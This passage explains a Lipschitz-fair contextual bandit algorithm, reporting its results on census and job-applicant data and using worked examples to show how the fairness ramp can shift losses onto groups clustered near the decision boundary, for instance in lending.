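They also ran the algorithm on two classification datasets turned into bandit problems. One has 43,303 census records, with an income above $50,000 as the label, and the other has 73,462 records of job applicants, with employment as the label. After 32,768 rounds, loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on the census data and from 54.0% to 57.5% on the job applicant data.

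Before running these tests, Xue and colleagues compressed the 11 or 12 original features into three combined scores and measured similarity using those scores. Two people with similar combined scores can still differ in ways that matter for the decision. The choice of distance therefore determines whom the rule protects, and the theory takes that choice as given.

### Which groups lie near the boundary

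The accuracy figures are averages over everyone, but the limit causes losses only for people on the ramp. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the million people in the L = 5 example, and all of its members score between 0.4 and 0.6, while the majority's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ramp gives the worse arm to 25% of the minority and 5% of the majority, so the minority bears about 21% of the total loss. Nash bargaining could shift some of this loss to the majority only by giving people with the same score different chances of getting each arm.

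An uneven spread of scores can make the imbalance larger. Suppose four times as many people score just above 0.5 as just below it. By direct calculation, the best policy with L = 5 then raises the chance of arm 1 at the boundary from 1/2 to 2/3. This helps the people above the boundary, for whom arm 1 is better. The people below it make up a fifth of those nearby but bear two-thirds of the loss. If they come mainly from one small group, a rule meant to protect individuals concentrates the loss on that group.

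Each person's loss in reward is small, because the two arms are almost equally good near the boundary. In medicine, the reward may be the patient's own health, so a small loss of reward is a small loss to the patient. In lending, the reward is usually the lender's profit. The lender is almost indifferent about applicants near the boundary, but those applicants may care a great deal about getting the loan. An applicant at 0.55 would have been sure of a loan without the ramp and now has a 25% chance of refusal, while one at 0.45 gains a 25% chance of approval. The rule therefore reduces lending to a group whose members mostly score just above the cut-off and increases it to a group whose members mostly score just below.
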